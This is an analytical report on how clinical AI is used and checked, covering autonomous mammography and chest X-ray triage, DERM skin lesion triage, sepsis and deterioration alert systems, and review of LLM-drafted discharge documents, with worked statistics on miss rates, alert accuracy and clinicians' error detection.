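OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, gives the counts behind the headline results.

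| AITIC outcome | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that no radiologist reads | 0 | 19,917 |
| Radiologist readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 15.2% more cancers, but it recalled 14.8% more women (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The whole interval was above the 5% relative increase the trial allowed, so the strategy failed the noninferiority test for recall. Recalls rose even though clearing nearly two-thirds of women without a reading should have prevented the unnecessary recalls that double reading causes among them. Radiologists using the AI strategy recalled about 15% of the women whose mammograms they read. They may have been responding to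 the software's marks, or to knowing that it had already removed the easy cases.

Together the strategies found 252 cancers. Only the standard strategy found 24 of them, and only the AI strategy found 54. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in exams that scored 7 or below and would have gone unread. Radiologists using the AI strategy read the exams for the other 13 but did not recall the women.

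*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. This overstates the AI strategy's advantage, as the like-for-like figures are 24 and 54. The AI strategy still detected more cancers, including 35% more in-situ cancers but only 10% more invasive ones.

Nine of the 11 cancers missed in unread scans were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, although fewer than half the women had this type of scan. Tomosynthesis readings fell by 65.5%, while detection and recall stayed about the same. The overall gain in detection and rise in recalls came from ordinary digital mammography. Eleven cases are too few to establish that the software is worse at clearing tomosynthesis scans, but a programme that uses tomosynthesis would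 want to check.

The parallel design made the comparison precise because each woman served as her own control, but it ruled out comparing interval cancers. A woman recalled by either strategy went on to diagnosis, so nobody could observe what would have happened under the other strategy alone. MASAI could compare interval cancers because its two groups received different screening.

According to ScreenPoint Medical, Transpara's US clearance and European certificate do not cover autonomous use. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AITIC researchers want further study of the legal and safety issues.

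### Seventeen workflows in one population: GEMINI

Results from Sweden and Spain are hard to compare because the women, software and radiologists all differed. GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in NHS Grampian in Scotland, compared 17 ways of using the same AI on one population. *Reflections on AI Evaluation for Breast Cancer Screening*, by the study's lead author in Springer Nature Communities, describes the method as a combination of live use and simulation. All the women received routine care, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Integration in Breast Cancer Screening Increases Detection Rate*.

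The workflows placed the software, Mia, at different points in the reading process and set it to different thresholds. The best combination used Mia both to replace one human reader and as an extra reader to catch cancers that people had missed, according to University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. This raised detection by 10.4% without more recalls and cut the workload by up to 31%, a smaller saving than in MASAI or AITIC. Other workflows had different strengths, so a service short of radiologists might reasonably choose differently from one that mainly wants to find more cancers.

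Simulating each set of rules on the same population removes one source of error, but it assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions under each. In AITIC, however, they recalled more women when they worked with AI on a preselected group. GEMINI was also small for a screening study. At usual detection rates, an increase of 10.4% among 10,889 women is around ten cancers. The University of Aberdeen notes that the UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI in breast screening and had judged the evidence insufficient in quality and quantity. A larger UK-wide trial, EDITH, is due to follow.

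*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled results from 13 earlier studies, covering 1.03 million screens, and found that triage detected 1.02 times as many cancers as ordinary double reading (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07). On that evidence, a programme can expect triage to maintain detection. The larger gains in MASAI and AITIC came from workflows that also gave radiologists AI marks.

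### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays are an obvious candidate for automation because they are numerous and a large share are normal. Software would report the most clearly normal images and leave the rest to radiologists. According to Nash and colleagues, Oxipit's ChestLink was the first product to receive a European CE mark for this use. In the UK, however, medical radiation regulations require a human operator to sign each report, which makes fully autonomous reporting illegal.

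Much of the evidence therefore comes from studies in which clinicians also read the images. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes one in which clinicians had called 37,048 X-rays normal and ChestLink could confidently report 9,821 of them. The software also called 426 images normal that the clinicians had called abnormal, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant.

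*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long silent deployment of a different product at five NHS hospital sites. The product analysed 63,083 X-rays and classed 12,422 as normal. Experts reviewed its disagreements with radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them subtle or overlapping lesions. Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays. The rate among X-rays classed as normal was 0.25%, or one in 400, which is more relevant to patients because only those X-rays would have gone unread by a person.

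Even a miss rate with the right denominator can mislead, because it depends on how common disease is. If *q* is the share of patients with an abnormality, then:

share of cases cleared = (1 − *q*) × specificity + *q* × (1 − sensitivity)

miss rate among cleared cases = *q* × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ share of cases cleared

When *q* is very small, the miss rate is low even if the software overlooks many of the abnormalities it was meant to find. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies, and its three largest datasets show this. The first and last columns below follow from the review's counts.

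| Dataset | X-rays with an abnormality | X-rays cleared by AI | Sensitivity | Misses per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 575,549 X-rays | 45% | 54.8% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| United Arab Emirates visa centres, 1,309,443 X-rays | 1.5% | 71.5% | 96.2% | 0.8 |
| India, 1,012,851 X-rays | 0.3% | 99.8% | 66.7% | 1.0 |

The miss rates are almost identical, yet the software in the Indian study missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. If it had labeled every image normal, it would have missed only about three abnormal X-rays per 1,000 images. A hospital considering such a product needs to know the product's sensitivity as well as its miss rate, preferably at the threshold the hospital intends to use.

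Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice, but acknowledge that comprehensive real-world trials are scarce. Only two of the 11 studies tested the software prospectively on incoming images. The larger one, the Russian study, has the same first author as the review. That study reports how the software sorted the images, which is weaker evidence than the outcomes of patients whose X-rays nobody read.

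### Skin lesions in the NHS

Some NHS patients assessed by DERM, software made by Skin Analytics, already leave an urgent cancer pathway without a specialist looking at their case. A family doctor refers a patient with a suspicious mole or other lesion, and a trained member of staff photographs it with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM then assigns the lesion to a category, or to the most serious one if it has features of several.

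NICE, which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, describes how DERM's results are used in its guidance *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). Patients with a benign result leave the urgent pathway and receive advice on what to watch for. If DERM suspects cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the images. DERM can also run with a "second read", in which a clinician checks the benign results before anyone is discharged.

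In May 2025, NICE conditionally recommended DERM for three years while its developer, Skin Analytics, gathers more evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and says they can move to autonomous use once they are confident in how the system works locally. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* reports that 25 NHS partners use DERM. In October 2026, the company's *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* announced a rollout across South East England, which it described as the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history.

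The pathway has many exclusions. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, list them for a hospital service in North West England:

- patients under 18 and patients with four or more lesions
- lesions larger than 2.3 cm, ulcerated lesions and those a doctor has already biopsied
- lesions on the palms, soles, genitals or mucous membranes
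- lesions under hair, tattoos or scars

About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, according to company data that NICE cites. NICE and NHS England also want a clinician to check the results of people with black or brown skin. Limited data suggest that DERM works as well for them, but skin cancer is rarer in these groups and there have been fewer cases to test it on. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send such cases to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them, which applies to about 2% to 4% of patients.

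Services that use a second read give the best evidence of what autonomous use would miss. At the hospital Earnshaw and colleagues studied, dermatologists checked every discharge that DERM proposed. Over three months they reviewed 311 lesions with an AI result, discharged 231 and sent 80 for an appointment. Four lesions that DERM had called benign turned out to be cancers: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, a type that rarely spreads. A larger evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a regional research body, found seven cancers among the 754 proposed discharges that the second reader overturned. Most were low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

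Second readers overturned 754 of the discharges that DERM proposed, or 36%, and hospital dermatologists later discharged 307 of those cases anyway. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) covers two hospitals where, according to NICE, second readers overturned 40% to 50%. The second read prevents some missed cancers but uses up much of the capacity that the AI was meant to free.

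NICE cites an estimate that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 urgent referrals, 7,500 are eligible for DERM and 6% of those are cancers (NICE's figure for urgent referrals in general). DERM alone would miss about 22 of the 450 cancers, and DERM with a second read would miss nine. Skin Analytics estimates that autonomous use in a hospital of this size would save about 900 dermatologist appointments. By this rough calculation, the second read would use about 70 appointments for each additional cancer caught. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those cancers are and on what happens to the people who would otherwise get the appointments, many of whom have also been waiting and some of whom will have cancer.

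The hospital's choice of which categories to discharge also matters. Earnshaw and colleagues found three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, among lesions that DERM had labelled actinic keratosis, a form of sun damage that can become cancerous. These patients had appointments with a dermatologist because their hospital sent that category to clinic. A hospital that used the same software but gave actinic keratoses low priority would have seen them later.

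### How errors in unread cases come to light

When a person reads the same image as the software, a disagreement can appear within days. If the software clears a case that no person reads, there is no second reading to disagree with it. The patient has a reassuring result and little reason to return until symptoms develop or the next screening appointment is due.

The AI in GEMINI flagged a small tumour in one participant, Yvonne Cook. In the University of Aberdeen's account, she says that it would otherwise have been found at her next mammogram three years later, or when it was large enough to feel. A cancer that software wrongly clears would be found in one of the same two ways. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals lose their usual audits of discrepancies between readers when radiologists stop reading normal X-rays, and that staff report too few problems with medical devices for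 incident reports to replace those audits.

They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the images that the AI has cleared. This can reveal errors before patients develop symptoms, but the sample has to be large. If a share *m* of cleared cases are misses, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one miss is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. At the miss rate in the trial by Storey and colleagues (0.25%), a hospital would need to audit about 1,200 X-rays for a 95% chance of including a miss. At AITIC's rate of 11 in 19,917, it would need about 5,400 mammograms.

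An audit also depends on the auditor noticing the cancer. According to ScreenPoint Medical, 91% of the cancers that AITIC's AI strategy left unread, or 10 of the 11, had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers. A single auditor of similar ability would therefore catch little more than half of them, and the sample would have to grow to almost 10,000 cases, half of all those the AI cleared in the trial's 22 months. Small audits can expose a gross failure, such as a faulty connection to a new scanner, but finding no missed cancers in a few hundred cases is only weak evidence against rare misses. Sampling more cases from particular groups, such as women who had tomosynthesis, would help to find problems that an overall average hides.

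Interval-cancer follow-up instead waits for missed cancers to be diagnosed between screening rounds. It needs no extra reading and can find cancers that both the AI and an auditor would overlook, but it is slow. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and completed two years of follow-up for everyone by December 2025. Even with more than 100,000 women, it could not establish whether the interval cancer rate had fallen. A single hospital would have too few women to detect a modest rise. An interval cancer also does not prove that the AI made an avoidable mistake, because the tumour may have been invisible or absent at screening. Someone has to review the original images to find out.

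Skin lesions are harder to follow up because patients have no routine second appointment. NIHR ARC KSS looked for patients who returned within six months and found no evidence that the second readers had discharged anyone wrongly. Six months is short for a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma, and a patient told that a lesion is benign may not come back at all.

### The five questions for triage

The columns below compare MASAI's workflow with AITIC's AI strategy, as it would work without the parallel reading, and with autonomous use of DERM.

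| Question | MASAI | AITIC's AI strategy | Autonomous DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the person act? | After the AI has scored the mammogram and before the woman gets a result | At the same point for scores of 8 to 10, and never for lower scores | After DERM has suspected cancer or pre-cancer, but not before a benign discharge |
| Which cases does the person see? | All of them, with two readers for a score of 10 | About 36% | Suspicious and ineligible lesions, plus benign results for people with black or brown skin where hospitals follow national guidance |
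| Does the person see the underlying evidence? | Yes, the mammograms | Yes, but only for the cases that reach a radiologist | Yes, the photographs or the patient, but only for the cases that reach a dermatologist |
| What happens if the person does nothing? | The mammogram waits for a reading | A low score stands as a normal result | A patient with a benign label leaves the urgent pathway |
| Who can stop the system? | The regional screening programme | The screening programme, whose radiologists would not see the cleared images | The hospital, which can return to second reads, while NICE can withdraw its recommendation |

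## Risk alerts that staff must assess and act on

Screening software usually scores an image once. Software that monitors patients for sepsis or deterioration (a decline that may end in intensive care or death) recalculates each patient's risk throughout the hospital stay and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Staff must then notice the alert, assess the patient and start treatment.

### From patient record to treatment

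COMPOSER, a sepsis model in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health, is a well-documented example. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe how an alert reaches a patient:

1. Every hour, the software takes vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medications from the patient's electronic record.
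2. It estimates the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the patient is too unlike those in the training data, it labels the case "indeterminate" instead.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the software writes the score and the main reasons for it into the record.
4. An alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart.
5. The nurse answers that there is no suspected infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately.
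6. A doctor who hears from the nurse decides whether to order antibiotics, fluids or more tests.

UC San Diego chose nurses to receive the alerts because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not open the right chart in time. To limit repeat alerts, the system turns the alert off for eight hours if the nurse suspects no infection, and for 12 hours after either of the other two answers.

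### How many alerts are right

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern a patient who has, or is about to develop, the condition. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 16 of the 20 ill patients, but also 98 of the 980 others. The positive predictive value is therefore about 14% (16 of 114 alerts), and staff assess roughly seven flagged patients for each one who is ill. The other four ill patients trigger no alert, so staff cannot find them by reviewing alerts, however carefully they do it.

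If *q* is the share of patients who are ill, then:

positive predictive value = *q* × sensitivity ÷ [*q* × sensitivity + (1 − *q*) × (1 − specificity)]

As with the brain haemorrhage tools, a larger share of alerts are right where the condition is more common. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were ill, 47% of alerts would be right, so a result from an intensive care unit is a poor guide to performance on an ordinary ward. Raising the alert threshold also increases that share. If it brought specificity up to 95% and sensitivity down to 60%, the original 1,000 patients would produce 12 true alerts and 49 false ones. Staff would have about half as many alerts to assess, but eight ill patients would go unflagged instead of four.

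Specificity must also be measured over a whole stay, because the software scores each patient many times. If patients who are not ill each had a 1% chance of a false alert every hour, and the hours were independent, about half of them would trigger one within three days. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the true figure would be lower, but a specificity of 99% per score can still lead to many interruptions for staff.

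Staff who keep checking alerts and finding nothing wrong may stop responding to them, which is known as alert fatigue. A hospital can use a silent deployment to estimate how many alerts to expect, but not how staff will react to them.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which means it would score a random stay with sepsis higher than a random stay without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

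The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%, while generating alerts for 18% of all patients, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Patient Safety Solutions gives the model's positive predictive value as 12%. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, with a positive predictive value of 7%, so the model did less than twice as well as chance on both measures. Some of the gap between these results and Epic's own may arise because the researchers defined sepsis using diagnostic criteria from US public health and insurance bodies, whereas Epic defined it by the treatment patients received.

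*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in 63% when the analysis used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. The figure was 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs in the record that doctors were already worried, and an alert based on those signs tells them little. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model itself.

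The Michigan records date from 2018 and 2019, so the findings don't establish how well newer sepsis models work. But they show why a hospital should test a model on its own patients before turning on the alerts.

### Three other designs

TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins, relies on clinicians to record whether they think a flagged patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that over two years at five hospitals, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, within an hour for 53% and within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. At the one hospital the paper studied, the developers had used clinicians' feedback to make TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This probably makes a larger share of the alerts correct, but it also gives staff less warning.

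In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the commercial version of TREWS, made by Bayesian Health (FDA, 2026). The clearance is for use alongside other evidence, not for diagnosing sepsis from the device alone. The device has not been validated for children, maternity patients, patients within 90 minutes of surgery or trauma patients who are not yet stable, according to the FDA record reproduced by Innolitics (2026). This kind of clearance rests on substantial equivalence to an existing device (CIDRAP, *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*), so it does not establish that the alerts save lives.

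At UC San Diego, COMPOSER produced an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses left only 5.9% of alerts unanswered, and for more than half of all alerts they said they would notify a doctor immediately. Boussina and colleagues compared 1,152 patients with sepsis in the five months after launch with 5,065 in the two years before. In-hospital mortality after launch was 9.5%. A statistical model based on earlier trends had predicted 11.4% (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%), so the estimated reduction was 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths.

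More than half of that reduction depends on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Actual mortality before launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only about 0.8 points. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two sites.

The number of alerts is another reason for caution about the estimate of 22 lives saved. In earlier testing, about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct. If that held in live use, about 225 alerts over the five months concerned patients with sepsis. At the predicted death rate, about 26 of those patients would have died, so the alerts alone would have had to prevent 22 of those deaths. Perhaps the live alerts were correct more often, or the flagged patients were sicker than average. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the launch may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general, which could have helped patients who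 never triggered an alert. Unless at least one of these explanations holds, the estimate is probably too high.

UC San Diego has since changed the system. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a 2025 version in which a language model examines the cases where COMPOSER's score is most uncertain. The model considers 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis, such as heart failure and a blood clot in the lung.

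*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes the Advance Alert Monitor, which Kaiser Permanente uses in its Northern California hospitals. Specially trained nurses monitor the scores remotely, and ward staff do not receive the alerts. When a score reaches the threshold, a remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the patient's doctor. The doctor can start a rescue plan, which may include a move to intensive care, or request an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then follows the case to make sure that staff complete the agreed steps.

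Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and February 2019. Escobar compared patients who triggered an alert at hospitals with the programme to patients who would have triggered one at hospitals still waiting for it. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second died. After adjustment for illness, time trends and differences between hospitals, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), or about three deaths avoided per 1,000 patients admitted to the wards. Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse under the programme, which is some evidence that it did not draw staff away from them.

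| | Epic Sepsis Model | TREWS | COMPOSER | Kaiser Permanente |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | 38,455 hospital stays | 469,419 hospital encounters | 6,217 patients with sepsis | 548,838 hospital stays |
| Alert rate | 18% of patients | About 7 per 100 encounters | 235 a month at two sites | One new alert a day per 35 patients |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 82% | 80% | 49% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 12% | 38% of evaluated alerts | 20% in earlier testing | Predicted risk of at least 8% at the threshold |
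| Who responds first | The patient's medical team | A clinician | An emergency department nurse | A remote nurse |
| Mortality result | Outside the scope of the validation | 18.7% lower with confirmation within three hours | 17% lower than predicted | 16% lower than without the programme |

The systems can't be ranked from the table because their results were measured differently. A TREWS alert counted as correct if a clinician confirmed it, whereas an Epic alert counted if the patient's records met a fixed definition of sepsis. Kaiser's model predicts intensive care transfers and deaths from any cause, most of which are harder to foresee than sepsis that has already begun.

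### What prompt confirmation can and cannot show

The TREWS mortality result is the most widely quoted of these figures and the easiest to misread. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, mortality was 18.7% lower among patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody evaluated in that time. Both groups had triggered an alert, so the comparison was between faster and slower staff responses. Response times were not random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the lower mortality.

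Freethink gives the example of an overstretched team, which may be slow to evaluate alerts and to do everything else. Suppose 100 flagged patients with sepsis arrive on well-staffed shifts and 100 on overstretched ones. The death rates are 10% and 20%, and prompt confirmation makes no difference to either. If staff promptly confirm 80 alerts on the well-staffed shifts and 40 on the overstretched ones, 16 of the 120 patients with prompt confirmation die (13.3%), compared with 14 of the other 80 (17.5%). Mortality is 24% lower with prompt confirmation only because a larger share of those patients arrived on well-staffed shifts.

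The bias could also work in the opposite direction and hide a real benefit. If clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look most ill, the promptly confirmed group will contain more people who were likely to die. The TREWS researchers adjusted for many such differences and described the result as an association. They could adjust only for what the records contained, which may not include how busy a team was or how worried a nurse looked.

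Even with perfect adjustment, the TREWS result would show only the value of confirming an alert promptly. It would not show how patients would have fared without any alert, and some of their doctors would have recognised the sepsis just as quickly without one. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, nonetheless presents the result as evidence that an alert can improve patients' outcomes.

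The same problem affects COMPOSER's data on antibiotics. For an otherwise identical patient, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify a doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Nurses presumably promised to notify a doctor when patients looked infected, and doctors would have treated many of those patients sooner anyway.

Kaiser's study avoids this problem because it counts every patient who crossed the threshold, regardless of how staff responded. But only the first three hospitals joined in random order, and Escobar found no consistent changes in vital-sign checks or treatments that could explain the lower mortality. A broader change in hospital culture may explain some of the reduction. CHARTwatch, a Canadian system that predicts patient deterioration, had a comparison group from the same period. *Machine Learning in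 Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study of 13,649 general medicine admissions before and after CHARTwatch's launch, alongside 8,470 admissions to units without alerts. Any change that affected the whole hospital should show up in both groups.

Poursoltan and colleagues also list regression discontinuity as an option. This method compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be almost equally ill. It needs no randomisation, but it estimates the alert's effect only for patients near the threshold.

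Randomised evidence is thinner and less impressive. In a Thai trial included in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. The alerts improved treatment, though not yet survival. Escobar cites an earlier randomised trial of deterioration alerts that shortened hospital stays but did not change intensive care admissions or hospital mortality. Such trials are rare. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 trials of clinical AI, only 14 of which tested systems using structured data such as health records.

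Non-randomised studies tend to report better results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Pooling makes an estimate more precise but does not remove any bias the studies share. Well-run alerts probably bring some treatment forward, but how many lives this saves is much less certain.

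### Should someone screen the alerts first?

Kaiser Permanente (2020) says its remote nurses screen alerts to spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. In the illustrative case, a reviewer who passed on 15 of the 16 true alerts and 29 of the 98 false ones would cut the number reaching the ward from 114 to 44 and raise the share that are true from 14% to 34%. However, one more ill patient would go without an alert, lowering the sensitivity of the whole arrangement from 80% to 75%.

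Screening gets more ill patients a response if the share of true alerts that the reviewer passes on, multiplied by the share of those that ward staff act on, is greater than the share staff would act on if they received every alert. If alert fatigue means that staff act on only 60% of true alerts without screening but 90% with it, screening raises the number of ill patients who get a response from about 10 to between 13 and 14. If staff already act on 90% without screening, it lowers the number from about 14 to between 13 and 14, and the hospital also pays for an extra team.

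Screening can therefore help most where staff ignore alerts, as many did with the Epic model. Escobar cites another study in which nurses largely ignored an automated early warning score and outcomes did not change. At UC San Diego, nurses answered 94% of COMPOSER's alerts, which leaves less room for improvement, although nurses may answer an alert without assessing the patient properly.

Delay matters more for some conditions than for others. Kaiser's alerts give 12 hours' warning and do not require an immediate response, so taking time for a short chart review does little harm. CIDRAP reports that each hour of delayed treatment for sepsis can reduce survival by 8%. A queue of unscreened alerts on a busy night could do real harm to patients who already have sepsis.

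An intermediary also adds a point where an alert can be missed. A remote nurse sees the chart but not the patient, and may dismiss an alert for someone who looks grey and confused but has unremarkable results. COMPOSER's bedside nurses also stand between the software and the doctor. If one of them wrongly rules out infection, or promises to call a doctor and then gets distracted, the pause between alerts means that no new one appears for hours. Kaiser's remote nurses reduce this risk by following each case after the first call instead of only passing alerts on.

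This follow-up requires staff. Kaiser spread the cost of its remote team across 21 hospitals, and Escobar acknowledges that many other hospitals may not be able to afford one. The participating hospitals also had rapid-response nurses who were available at all hours and had no regular patients. Their availability may have mattered as much as the screening, and the study could not separate the two effects.

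In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, Cheng (2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that sends alerts from Epic's deterioration model directly to the rapid-response team, without a nurse screening them first. The automatic notifications were associated with fewer inpatient deaths but more team activations. No one has to approve the call, though the team still decides on treatment. A screening nurse may therefore be unnecessary where a dedicated team can handle the extra calls. Neither study compared screened with direct alerts, and the best way to do so would be a trial that randomly assigned hospitals to one or the other.

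### The five questions for risk alerts

| Question | COMPOSER | Kaiser Permanente |
|---|---|---|
| When does the person act? | After the alert and before any treatment, but only once a nurse opens the chart | A remote nurse acts when the score reaches the threshold, and hospital staff act after the nurse's call |
| Which cases does the person see? | Nurses see alerts for patients above the threshold, and care for the rest as usual | Remote nurses review patients above the threshold, while about half of those who deteriorate never reach it |
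| Does the person see the underlying evidence? | Yes, the patient, the chart and the main reasons for the score | The remote nurse sees the chart, and the rapid-response nurse sees the patient |
| What happens if the person does nothing? | Usual care continues | Usual care continues, and ward staff do not know that there was an alert |
| Who can stop the system? | A nurse's answer pauses alerts for one patient, while the health system controls the model | The remote team can hold back a single alert, while Kaiser's leadership controls the programme |

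## AI drafts that clinicians edit and sign

Hospitals use AI drafts for discharge documents, visit notes, radiology reports and replies to patients' messages. A clinician who signs a draft is checking text, often about events from earlier in the week or from a colleague's shift, whereas staff who respond to a sepsis alert can examine the patient.

Researchers have studied AI drafting less than diagnosis or screening. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, only 11 covered administration and documentation. All 11 required a person to review and sign off on the AI's output, but only three measured efficiency objectively and only four measured output quality against an external answer.

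### From source to signature

A draft usually goes through seven steps:

1. The software collects its source material, such as a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions, or a recording of a consultation.
2. It selects what to use, because a hospital record can contain hundreds of notes.
3. A language model writes the draft.
4. The clinician reads the draft, ideally with the source material open beside it.
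5. The clinician corrects, adds and deletes text.
6. The clinician signs.
7. The hospital releases the document to the patient, the family doctor or the next team, and files it in the record.

Some systems apply fixed rules after the third step. The Korean system in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* drafts a discharge note from the first emergency record and the prescription list, then uses rules to simplify medicine names and insert standard advice for patients.

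A mistake in the selection step is not visible in the draft. A mistake missed in review (a residual error) can also spread. Once the document is in the record, the next doctor will read it as a colleague's statement, and the software may use it as source material for another draft.

### Inventions, omissions and misreadings

Errors in drafts need different checks depending on how the text departs from the source. The examples below are illustrative.

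| Error | Example | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | The draft mentions a follow-up appointment that nobody booked | Look for each statement in the source |
| Omission | The draft leaves out a penicillin allergy | Read the source and look for each important fact in the draft |
| Plausible misreading | The source gives an oxygen level "on RA", meaning room air, and the draft says "right arm" | Compare the statement with the exact words it came from |

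Omissions take the longest to find, because the reviewer has to read the record itself, which the draft was meant to make unnecessary. A quick search of the record can miss misreadings. If the draft misinterprets an oxygen level, for example, a hurried reviewer might find the number in the record and accept the draft's interpretation.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) counted errors in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of these summaries, 42% contained invented content, 47% omitted relevant information and 10% contained inaccurate information. GPT-4 is now an old model and current software may do much better, but it is still useful to know where the errors occurred. Inventions and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions were concentrated in the physical examination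 and the history of the complaint. A doctor who checked only the plan would have missed most of the omissions. Few of the errors were dangerous. Their average score for potential harm was 0.57 out of 7, though three scored high enough to suggest possible permanent harm.

### The paediatric emergency trial

A randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department, posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026, measured how many errors clinicians removed before signing. Yesil (2026) gives its main results in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*. The researchers assigned 153 children to two groups. Clinicians assembled discharge documents from standard templates for one group and edited drafts from an open-weight language model, run on the hospital's own computers, for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

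| What clinicians did with the AI drafts | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the draft before signing | 48 of 58 drafts | 83% |
| Removed an unsupported addition | 18 of 22 additions | 82% |
| Corrected a wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 6 of 22 expansions | 27% |

The same clinicians, working on the same documents, were three times as likely to remove an addition as to correct an abbreviation. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 22 errors of each type. Assuming the errors are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because several errors may have come from the same document or clinician.

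The edit rate does not show this difference because it counts documents with any change at all. If clinicians had changed only the punctuation in those 48 drafts, the rate would still have been 83%, with all 44 errors left in place. A manager therefore could not tell from the edit rate whether clinicians were reading carefully and catching most of the mistakes.

Combining the two types of error into one detection rate is not much better, because that rate depends on the mix of errors. Clinicians dealt with 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%. If an updated model produced 11 unsupported additions and 33 wrong expansions, clinicians who caught each type at the same rate as before would remove nine additions and correct nine expansions. Their overall detection rate would fall to 41%.

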